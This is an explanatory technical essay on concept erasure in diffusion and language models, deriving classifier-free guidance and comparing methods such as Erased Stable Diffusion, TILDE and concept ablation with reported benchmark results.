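# From negative-guidance erasure in diffusion models to self-conditioned erasure in language models

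## How image and text generators are conditioned, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it stops producing one chosen thing but otherwise behaves as before. That thing may be a painter's style, a kind of object, the content of a novel or a field of hazardous knowledge. Interest grew with the open release of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. Its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned images from the web, and users soon found that it could imitate living artists and sometimes produced nudity nobody had requested. Language models raise the same problem with copyrighted books and information about weapons.

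An obvious remedy is to clean the training data and train again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Filtering finished images takes far less computation, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. The paper introduces Erased Stable Diffusion, which trains a copy of the model to steer away from a named concept, using the original model's predictions as the training signal. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to text in a method called Erasure of Language Memory. Both methods rely on a calculation called classifier-free guidance,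 and understanding it requires knowing how each kind of generator takes in a prompt.

### From prompt to image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, the developers take a real image, add a known amount of random noise, and have a neural network predict the noise from the result. Write x for the noisy image, c for the caption, ε for the noise and e(x, c) for the prediction. The training loss is the average of

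‖ε − e(x, c)‖²

over many images, captions and noise levels. (The network also receives the noise level, which the notation here leaves out.) To generate, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, feeds the result back into the network and repeats, often about fifty times, until an image remains.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021) reduced the computation this requires by running the whole process on a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion follows this design. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three components: an autoencoder, which compresses images and turns the compressed form back into pixels; a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a list of vectors; and the denoising network between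 them, a U-Net. From here on, x stands for the compressed noisy image.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each such layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where the queries Q come from the image features, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is the length of a query. For every position in the image, the layer scores how well that position's query matches each text key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the text values. The output is therefore a mixture of vectors derived from the prompt, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, and the image features decide only the proportions. Other layers never see the text. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images made from different prompts, the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only where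 the prompt contained the word "car", whereas the self-attention layers, in which image features attend to one another, contributed either way.

During training, the developers replace the caption with an empty one with some fixed probability. The same network therefore learns to make two predictions that are important for erasure: e(x, c), the noise given the prompt, and e(x), the noise given no prompt.

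### From prefix to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next. A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability, up to an additive constant that all tokens share at that step. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

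A language model is conditioned on a prefix, which is a run of earlier tokens in the same stream. The model processes the prefix with the same layers as every other token, without the separate text encoder or cross-attention that Stable Diffusion uses. Dropping the prefix gives an unconditional prediction. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that this requires no special training, because language models learn from windows of limited length and so already continue text whose beginning is missing.

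### The classifier inside the generator

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out to make image generators follow their condition more closely. Earlier researchers had done so with a second network, a classifier that estimated p(c|x), the probability that label c fits the noisy image x. Bayes' rule shows why the second network is dispensable:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x)

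A generator trained with and without captions models both p(x|c) and p(x). By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) = p(c) p(x|c)/p(x). Since p(c) is the same for every image, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is an implicit classifier. The more the prompt raises an image's probability, the larger the ratio.

Guidance multiplies the unconditional distribution by this classifier raised to a power α:

p̂(x|c) ∝ p(x) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^α

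In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p̂(x|c) = log p(x) + α[log p(x|c) − log p(x)] + constant

At α = 0 the prompt has no influence, and α = 1 gives the ordinary conditional distribution. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever the prompt changes. Negative guidance uses a negative α, which makes images that fit the prompt less probable than they would be with no prompt.

A diffusion network does not output log p(x). Its noise prediction approximates the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest, multiplied by −σ, where σ is the noise level. Taking the gradient of every term in the equation above and multiplying by −σ gives the form that image generators use:

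ẽ(x, c) = e(x) + α[e(x, c) − e(x)]

The constant has zero gradient, so it drops out. Ho and Salimans write the same expression as (1 + w)e(x, c) − w·e(x), so their guidance strength w equals α − 1, which matters when comparing guidance strengths across papers.

For a language model, let t be a candidate next token and h the text so far. The derivation runs as before and gives

P̂(t|h, c) ∝ P(t|h) · [P(t|h, c) / P(t|h)]^α

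or, in logarithms,

log P̂(t|h, c) = log P(t|h) + α[log P(t|h, c) − log P(t|h)] + constant

As with images, the added term is the log probability with the condition minus the log probability without it, all multiplied by α. An image generator applies this term as a gradient, while a language model applies it as one number per token.

For example, suppose only three words can follow "The painting shows a". Without a prefix, the model gives "starry" a probability of 10%, "red" 30% and "small" 60%. A prefix about Van Gogh changes these to 40%, 30% and 30%. The ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 4, 1 and ½, and different powers of these ratios give the following probabilities after rescaling.

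| α | "starry" | "red" | "small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prefix) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 (ordinary prefix) | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 (guidance) | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| −1 (negative guidance) | 2% | 20% | 79% |

Under negative guidance, "starry" nearly disappears, and most of the probability it loses goes to "small", which the prefix had made less likely. "Red" has a ratio of 1, so its probability changes only because the three probabilities must sum to one.

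The derivation assumes exact probabilities, but trained networks only approximate them. Ho and Salimans warn that the learned difference e(x, c) − e(x) is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, and that a classifier obtained by inverting an imperfect generator may not be a good one. Guidance for text is also approximate, because rescaling the probabilities at every token produces a different distribution over whole passages than reweighting whole passages once. The implicit classifier is therefore a reason to try guidance, and experiments have to show how well it works. Erasure methods have the same problem, since a model that separates a concept poorly from similar concepts will also give a poor training target for removing it.

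Guidance is much better established in image generation than in text generation, but Sanchez and colleagues found that it can improve language models. With α = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On arithmetic problems that require step-by-step reasoning, mild guidance helped, but strong guidance lowered accuracy. Guidance also requires two predictions per token, which nearly doubles the computation, and *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it has not become a standard part of running large language models.

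Sanchez and colleagues also use a "negative prompt" as the baseline of the extrapolation, in place of the unconditional prediction, so that generation moves from one description towards another. Erasure of Language Memory uses a similar contrast between a prefix introducing an expert and one introducing a novice.

Researchers steered generators away from unwanted content before anyone trained that steering into the weights. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), Schick, Udupa and Schütze computed next-word probabilities twice, once normally and once after a sentence stating that the text contains, for example, a threat. They then lowered the probability of every word that the added sentence had made more likely. Their method is related to guidance but is not an instance of it, because the penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities rather than a ratio raised to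 a power. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) built directly on classifier-free guidance. It added a third noise prediction to Stable Diffusion, conditioned on a list of themes such as violence and nudity, and steered away from that prediction. Both techniques leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can skip the extra step.

### Three things "erasure" can mean

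Putting the correction into the weights closes that loophole. Whether it also removes the concept depends on what "removal" means, and researchers use the word for at least three aims.

The most modest definition of erasing a concept is that the model should not produce it when asked. Kim and Qi define concept erasure this way, requiring that a prompt containing the erased concept must not yield an image typical of it. A request for a painting in a certain artist's style may still return a painting, as long as it does not resemble that artist's work.

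A stricter aim is that no input should make the model produce the concept. Inputs include reworded prompts, text vectors optimised to bring the concept back, images with a part masked out for the model to fill in, and half-denoised images from the original model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested several erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. For the variant of Erased Stable Diffusion that retrains only cross-attention layers, an automatic classifier found the erased concept in 3.6% of images under ordinary prompts, and in 65.9% after a search for an input vector that would revive it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it rules out only the inputs that the search could reach.

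The third aim is to make the erased model match one that never trained on the concept. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two versions of this aim. If a developer has a handful of examples of some behaviour, "untraining" should give a model indistinguishable from one trained on everything except that handful. "Unlearning", in the paper's sense, should give a model indistinguishable from one trained without any example of the behaviour, including those the developer never collected. In the paper's illustration, the training data are shapes and the handful contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, while after unlearning it recognises neither circles nor stars. Both definitions compare distributions of models, because two training runs with different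 random seeds never end with quite the same weights.

Concept erasure is closer to unlearning in this sense, but nobody can list every training example that contributed to a concept. Gandikota and colleagues gave this as their reason for treating erasure as a different problem from deleting known training items. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that removal applies to discrete pieces of data before training and cannot target a pattern that a model has already learned from many of them, such as "Spiderman" or how to make a toxic molecule. Triantafillou, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and her 2026 co-authors accept that the full set of examples is often impossible to specify and offer their definition as a conceptual one. That seems the right way to take it, because the definition establishes what success would be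 even where no one can build the comparison model.

The three aims are not successively stricter, because a model can meet the third, the comparison to an untouched model, and still fail the first. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because generative models combine what they have learned. Conversely, a language model that answers every question about viruses with gibberish reveals nothing hazardous but fails the third aim, because a model trained without data on hazardous virology would still write fluent sentences about viruses.

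"Like a model never trained on it" can also refer to either a model's behavior or its weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful when the model behaves similarly to a retrained one, while the older formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues review concerns the weights themselves. The choice matters because a model can match the outputs of one trained on filtered data almost perfectly and still regain the missing ability much faster than that model under further training, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds that no existing method reliably meets the stricter standard of equivalence to retraining. For that reason, *SoK* (2025), which reviews unlearning in language models, treats suppression of outputs as the more pragmatic goal.

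### Training tools and tests

Most of the erasure methods covered here are forms of distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The teacher is usually the frozen original, and the student starts as a copy of it. The copy already reproduces the teacher's outputs, so the method alters them before using them as training targets, for instance by negative guidance. For an image model, the loss is the squared distance between the student's noise prediction and the target prediction. For a language model, it is typically the cross-entropy between the student's next-token distribution and the target distribution, which is lowest when the two are equal.

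The student can be trained without changing all its weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training adjusts only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 entries to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. This limits how the layer can change, and Gandikota and colleagues found in their language-model work that adapters on early layers damaged unrelated knowledge less than general fine-tuning did.

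Training on text also requires a forget set of documents about the target concept and a retain set of other documents on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In research on deleting personal data, the two sets together make up the training data, but Lee and colleagues explain that research on removing capabilities uses curated samples, which don't have to come from the training data.

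Researchers commonly check the result with two multiple-choice tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote its questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing the test does not spread the most sensitive facts. The paper's conference version has 3,668 questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU has the same format but covers general school, university and professional subjects, so a fall in its score after erasure indicates that the model has also lost general knowledge.

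Gandikota and colleagues found that, before erasure, the language model Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions, 44.3% on cybersecurity and 58.5% on MMLU. Falling to chance, or 25%, would lower the biology score by 39 points but the cybersecurity score by only 19. Li and colleagues regard a low WMDP score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, they write, since it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. A low score calls for more caution after erasure than in a model that never had the knowledge. Because the test uses direct questions, a score near 25% is evidence that the model no longer gives the answers when asked, but it does not show whether erasure has met the two stricter aims.

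## Erased Stable Diffusion: training a model to steer away from a named concept

Gandikota and colleagues designed Erased Stable Diffusion to train a model's weights to do the kind of steering that Safe Latent Diffusion performs at generation time. The developer supplies only the name of the target concept, such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity", without any images or a list of things to preserve.

### From a ratio of probabilities to a training target

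The derivation starts from the images that the edited model ought to produce. Let P be the original model's distribution, Pₛ the student's and c the target concept. The goal is

Pₛ(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

Here P(c|x) is the probability that caption c fits image x under the implicit classifier in Ho and Salimans's derivation. Dividing by it makes images that fit the caption less probable relative to images that do not, and a larger erasure strength η strengthens this effect.

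Bayes' rule replaces P(c|x) with P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). In logarithms, this gives

log Pₛ(x) = log P(x) − η[log P(x|c) − log P(x)] + constant

The constant collects P(c) and the normalising factor, neither of which depends on the image. Taking the gradient removes it, and multiplying by −σ turns each remaining gradient into a noise prediction, as it did for ordinary guidance:

target = e(x) − η[e(x, c) − e(x)]

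This is classifier-free guidance with α = −η. The original model can already compute every term, which is why the method needs no images.

The step from this formula to training is less rigorous than the algebra. The formula describes Pₛ(x), a distribution with no prompt, but training makes the student's prediction under the prompt c match the target. The student therefore learns to respond to "Van Gogh" with images of any subject, made less like Van Gogh's. The derivation does not specify how the student should respond to other prompts.

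### One training step

At each step, the program gives the student the prompt c and some random noise, and stops the denoising partway. The result is a half-finished image x, which early in training shows signs of the concept. The program then runs the frozen teacher on x twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two predictions into the target. Finally, it runs the student on x with the prompt c and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

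‖eₛ(x, c) − (e(x) − η[e(x, c) − e(x)])‖²

where eₛ is the student's prediction. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 such steps with one image each.

Ordinary diffusion training uses real images and known noise, but here the student generates the image and the teacher provides the target. The paper also describes a variant for erasing a single artwork, in which x is obtained by adding noise to that artwork. Erasing *Starry Night* this way barely changed how the model rendered Van Gogh's style or other famous paintings, but erasing several artworks at once distorted others that the model had memorised.

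The student is trained only on the name c, so the loss has no term that preserves its output on other prompts or erases other ways of asking for the same thing. Training can affect those prompts only through the weights they share with c, and the effect is partial. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted for the tower by name. It appeared in an average of 38 images out of 100, compared with 79 before erasure.

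Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, tested whether erasing an everyday object by name also removes it when the prompt uses a related term. They trained only the cross-attention layers. Erasure reduced the share of images containing the object from 83% to 3% when the prompt used the erased name, but only from 92% to 40% when it used a synonym or a closely related term, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat".

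### A worked example

A noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers, one for each entry of the compressed image. Suppose that for one entry the teacher predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt contributes the difference, 0.3. With η = 1, the target is

0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1

so the student has to learn to predict −0.1 where the original predicts 0.5.

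The effect on finished images is larger, because users normally generate with guidance. For their nudity tests, Gandikota and colleagues set the guidance scale to 7.5. At that scale, the original model's guided prediction is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

If the student's unconditional prediction is still 0.2, its guided prediction is

0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05

Guidance multiplies the prompt's contribution, and training has reversed its sign. The student at a guidance scale of 7.5 therefore makes the same prediction as the original model would under negative guidance with α = −7.5.

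Even η = 0 would stop the prompt from having any effect, because the target would then be 0.2, the same as the unconditional prediction, and guidance would have nothing to amplify. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) describes a method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, that trains towards this target. The method's developers suspected that the guidance term made Erased Stable Diffusion's training unstable.

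The calculation holds only if the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2, which the loss does not ensure. Hong and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both predictions, so training one can shift the other. Suppose the student reaches −0.1 under the prompt as intended, but its unconditional prediction falls from 0.2 to 0. The guided prediction is then 7.5 × (−0.1) = −0.75 rather than −2.05. This drift also affects unrelated prompts, because guidance uses the unconditional prediction for every prompt. Hong and colleagues' method adds a penalty for any change in that prediction.

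### Which layers to train

The loss can train any subset of the student's weights, and Gandikota and colleagues found that the choice determines how far the erasure spreads. Their ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the U-Net. ESD-u trains the U-Net's other layers, which help draw an object or style whether or not the prompt mentions it.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-x for erasing a named artist. Using it to erase Van Gogh removed his style from images whose prompts named him and changed other artists' styles very little. ESD-u also removed features of his style from images in other painters' styles.

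That wider reach is an advantage for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Many of the 4,703 prompts in the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark never mention nudity. In the benchmark's sexual-content category, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images. ESD-x with η = 3 lowered this to 23%, and ESD-u with η = 1 lowered it to 16%. Although the same ESD-u model was trained only on the word "nudity", it also reduced flagged images in the hate category from 40% to 25%.

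### Results in 2023 and since

On the full set of 4,703 prompts, ESD-u with η = 1 reduced the number of images flagged for nudity from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0. Image quality on ordinary captions did not suffer at this strength. The erased model had an FID of 13.68, compared with 14.50 for the original. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

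To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and generated 500 images of every class from each model. A standard image classifier recognised the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's images. After erasure, it recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images and the other nine in 63.2%, so erasing one object lowered recognition of the others by an average of 15 percentage points.

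Individual classes varied widely around these averages. Erasing the French horn lowered that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also lowered the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

Thirteen participants judged how well ESD-x erased artistic styles. They looked at five genuine works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a sixth image was by the same artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists, at 3.16. After ESD-x had erased the artist, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion. ESD-x images imitating artists that had not been erased averaged 2.92, so erasure also weakened the imitation of other artists somewhat. The study was small and covered only five styles, but the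 drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is many times the margin of error.

Gandikota and colleagues also erased nudity at three strengths and measured how well a classifier could still recognise the ten object classes:

| η | Nudity erased | Reduction in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removed about half of the nudity that remained at η = 1, but harmed unrelated objects nearly five times as much. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for the same kind of target in autoregressive image generators, which produce an image token by token, much as a language model produces text. The best strength differed between models. Liquid did best with η between 2 and 3, while in EMU3-GEN larger values erased more but sharply reduced image quality.

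The 2023 paper claims that users cannot circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, which would make the weights safe to distribute. Its experiments measured what the model produced under ordinary prompts, and later recovery tests showed that the claim was wrong.

By that measure, the method also works on newer generators. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, applied it to two models that predict velocity instead of noise, which leaves the form of the target unchanged. On 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, NudeNet, the detector behind the 2023 counts, flagged 24% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large before erasure and 8% afterwards. For FLUX Dev, the rate fell from 26% to 6%. A second detector gave a much less favourable result, with the rate falling from 54% to 39% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 61% to 33% for FLUX Dev. The measured reduction in nudity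 therefore depends heavily on the detector.

The method was less effective on models that other developers had sped up to generate an image in one to four steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the NudeNet rate fell only from 32% to 15%. Ziv and Sharif trace part of the problem to the difference e(x, c) − e(x). Turbo learned to reproduce guided predictions in a single pass, so its conditional prediction already includes guidance, while its unconditional prediction changed only as a side effect. For "nudity", the cosine similarity between this difference in Turbo and in the slower model it came from was only 0.30, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. They don't present this as a full causal account, but it fits the derivation, in which the student learns what to avoid only from this difference.

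### Erasure as tilting a distribution

Gandikota and colleagues read their formula as a kind of set subtraction, "A and not B". Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, show that it means something else. They study negative prompts at generation time, which rest on the same ratio. By the rules of probability, the distribution of images that do not show c is proportional to P(x)(1 − P(c\|x)). The two formulas multiply an image's original probability by very different factors:

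| Probability that the image shows c | Factor in Erased Stable Diffusion (η = 1) | Factor for "not c" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The images in the last two rows probably lack the concept, and the "not c" formula treats them almost alike. The ratio used for erasure makes the last image 100 times more probable relative to the one above it, so it also shifts probability among harmless images towards those least like the concept. If the classifier gave the concept zero probability across a whole range of images, the ratio might not define a probability distribution.

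Koulischer and colleagues correct this by scaling the push according to how likely the image is to show the concept, so that it fades to nothing for unrelated images. In a one-dimensional example, their version recovered the correct distribution, while ordinary negative guidance failed completely. They caution that the failure may be less severe for real images. Erased Stable Diffusion probably avoids some of this failure too, because it trains on images that the student generates under the prompt c, and early in training most of these resemble the concept.

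George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, begin by asking which distribution erasure should aim for. Their answer is the one closest to the original model's, prompt by prompt, among those that keep the average evidence of the concept below a set limit. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. For a prompt y, the solution is

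P*(x|y) ∝ P(x|y) · exp(−βE(x))

The "energy" E(x) is a score of zero or more for how strongly the image shows the concept, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reweighting a distribution by an exponential factor like this is called tilting.

The formula behind Erased Stable Diffusion is also a tilt. Dividing by P(c|x)^η is the same as multiplying by exp(−η log P(c|x)), so the energy is log P(c|x) and β is η. George and colleagues remark, without working through this case, that methods of hard suppression correspond to extreme tilts. The algebra supports them. Since P(x|c) is proportional to P(x)P(c|x), the target can be rewritten in terms of what the original model produces under the prompt c:

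P(x) / P(c|x)^η ∝ P(x|c) / P(c|x)^(η+1)

One power of P(c|x) cancels the prompt, and the remaining η powers steer the model away from the concept. The energy in Erased Stable Diffusion uses the logarithm of P(c|x), which keeps falling as an image becomes less like the concept, so no image is neutral. In TILDE, the energy is zero for every image whose measured similarity to the concept is below a threshold, so those images keep their relative probabilities.

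George and colleagues tested the threshold by erasing Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the threshold, the method erased Pikachu from 99% of images, and the model still drew related concepts correctly in 76% of cases and general ones in 88%. Without it, the method erased Pikachu completely, but the model drew related concepts correctly in only 8% of cases and general ones in 49%. This is only indirect evidence about Erased Stable Diffusion, which uses a different energy, but it shows that penalizing every image can badly damage a model's ability to draw other concepts.

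Their direct comparison of ESD-x and TILDE supports the same conclusion. Across four characters and celebrities, ESD-x erased the target in 98% of images and left accuracy on related concepts at 23%, while TILDE achieved 99% and 64%. For artistic styles, the gap in related-concept accuracy was smaller, at 71% for ESD-x and 76% for TILDE, but ESD-x erased the target in 70% of images and TILDE in 88%.

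TILDE thus keeps the 2023 derivation but reinterprets its target as a strongly tilted distribution, rather than the original distribution with one concept removed. Trained models may also change less than the formula implies. Lu and colleagues tracked the images that ESD-x and ESD-u produced under the erased prompt as the erasure grew stronger. The images moved towards what the model generates with no prompt, and stronger edits then changed them little. Their content also varied widely, whereas some other erasure methods often settled on one consistent substitute. One would expect this variety from a training target that specifies what to avoid but not what to replace it with.

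## Concept ablation: replacing a concept with a broader one

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) let the user choose what replaces the target concept, in work done at the same time as that of Gandikota and colleagues. The user names an anchor, such as "cat" to replace Grumpy Cat, a cat famous online. Training then teaches the model to respond to the target's name with images of the anchor. If the target is Van Gogh's style, a request for olive trees in that style should return an ordinary painting of olive trees. Ablating one concept takes about five minutes.

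### From two distributions to two noise predictions

Let c be a prompt containing the target, such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat", and let a be the same prompt with the anchor in its place, "photo of a cat". As before, P is the original model's distribution and Pₛ the student's. Training should minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D( P(x₀, …, x_T | a) ‖ Pₛ(x₀, …, x_T | c) )

where x_T is pure noise, x₀ is the finished image and the terms between them are the half-denoised images. The divergence is the average, over sequences that the original model generates for "cat", of the logarithm of P divided by Pₛ. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

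The model generates each image in the sequence from the one before it, so the probability of the whole sequence is a product with one factor per step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Both models start from the same random noise, so that factor cancels, leaving the sum over all steps t of the average of

D( P(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, a) ‖ Pₛ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) )

Each of these one-step distributions is normal, with a fixed variance and a mean that combines xₜ linearly with the predicted noise. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. Both means contain the same multiple of xₜ, so only the noise predictions remain:

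wₜ ‖e(xₜ, a) − eₛ(xₜ, c)‖²

where wₜ is a constant for each step. The training target is therefore e(x, a), the original model's own prediction under the anchor prompt.

Kumari and colleagues save time by adding noise to a finished image of the anchor to obtain xₜ, instead of running the denoising process at every training step. They save memory by taking the anchor prediction from the student itself, without letting the loss adjust it directly, so they need no frozen teacher. This assumes that the student's response to the anchor prompt barely changes, but the loss does not enforce that assumption, because any two equal predictions make it zero. A regularising loss, the ordinary diffusion loss on anchor images paired with their own prompts, helps here. They justify this loss by noting that the target's name may contain the anchor word, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat".

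### Matching a prediction or matching noise

The procedure above is the model-based variant. The noise-based variant pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with an image of a random cat and trains on the pair as if it were a genuine captioned photograph. Its loss is

‖ε − eₛ(x, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added to the cat image.

Kumari and colleagues compared the variants on four characters, replacing Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", Nemo with "fish" and R2D2 with "robot". The model-based variant converged faster and did as well or better, with the clearest improvement on Nemo. Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated the comparison on Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh and also found the model-based variant better.

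The likely reason is that both variants train the model toward nearly the same prediction, but the model-based one has a less noisy training signal. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same x, so the best prediction is the average of the possible values of ε, and e(x, a) already estimates that average. Suppose the average for one entry is 0.2. Noise-based training might use a target of 1.1 in one step and −0.7 in another, so the model has to learn 0.2 from many such targets. Model-based training uses a target of about 0.2 each time.

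Both studies measured success mainly with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. When Garg and Tiwari ablated the Starbucks logo, it disappeared from the images they examined, but the CLIP score did not fall drastically, because CLIP compares the whole image with the whole prompt. CLIP scores are therefore better for ranking variants than for judging whether a concept is gone.

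### Making the training data

The method needs no real images. For a character, Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 200 prompts containing the anchor word and had the original model generate 1,000 images from them. They then replaced the anchor word with the target's name in each prompt. For a style, they retrieved 200 captions similar to the word "painting" and appended phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". Training on 200 images preserved related concepts slightly less well, and training on 10,000 brought no improvement. Using fewer distinct prompts slowed training.

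The student thus trains on noisy images of the anchor, whereas Erased Stable Diffusion trains on half-finished images that the student generates under the target's name. Concept ablation uses the anchor's images because the KL divergence, in the direction it minimizes, averages over them. Kumari and colleagues also tried an approximation to the reverse divergence, which averages over images of the target. This version did slightly better on styles and worse on characters. It could also remove famous paintings, but the standard version still produced *Starry Night* after ablating Van Gogh when the prompt gave the title.

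The method can also stop a model from copying particular training images, using paraphrases of the caption that triggers the copy as anchor prompts. Some paraphrases trigger it too, so Kumari and colleagues moved the worst of them to the target prompts and filtered copies out of the images used for fine-tuning. Across eight memorised images, the share of generated images that were near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

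### Loss maximisation and the choice of layers

As a baseline, Kumari and colleagues trained a model to become worse at predicting noise for images of the target. It minimises

max(1 − L, 0) + λ‖θₛ − θ‖

where L is the diffusion loss on images of the target, and θ and θₛ are the original and student weights. The first term pushes L up until it reaches 1, and the second limits how far the weights move. With longer training, the images became increasingly noisy and related concepts deteriorated. After the baseline had erased R2D2, for example, the model's images of BB8, another *Star Wars* robot, changed more than they did after ablation. This is unsurprising, since any sufficiently wrong prediction raises the loss, whether or not it leads to a coherent image.

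They compared three sets of parameters to train for ablation: the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the text embedding, and the whole U-Net. The text embedding is the table in which the text encoder looks up a vector for each token. Training only this table removed the characters about as well as training cross-attention, and preserved related concepts slightly better. However, a small spelling mistake in a character's name was enough to bring the character back, while cross-attention training was much more robust to such mistakes.

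A misspelled name probably breaks into different tokens, whose vectors the training never changed. The text encoder can still produce a representation close to the name's usual one, and the unedited U-Net then generates the character. Editing the key and value matrices changes how the U-Net processes any similar text vector, however the user spelled the name. Training the whole U-Net worked best for memorised images.

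Ablation had little effect on images from unrelated captions, with an average FID of 16.99 compared with 16.35 for the original model. Unlike Gandikota and colleagues, Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can train the concept back in.

### What to avoid and what to draw instead

In the earlier one-entry example, the original model predicted 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". To compare the two kinds of target, suppose it predicts 0.3 for "painting" and the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2 after training.

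| Model | Prediction for "Van Gogh" | With guidance at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (η = 1) | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| Concept ablation (anchor "painting") | 0.3 | 0.95 |

The last value, 0.95, is what the original model would predict for "painting" at the same guidance scale. Guidance therefore strengthens a result that the model can already produce. The negative target, by contrast, is an extrapolation and may not lead to a realistic image.

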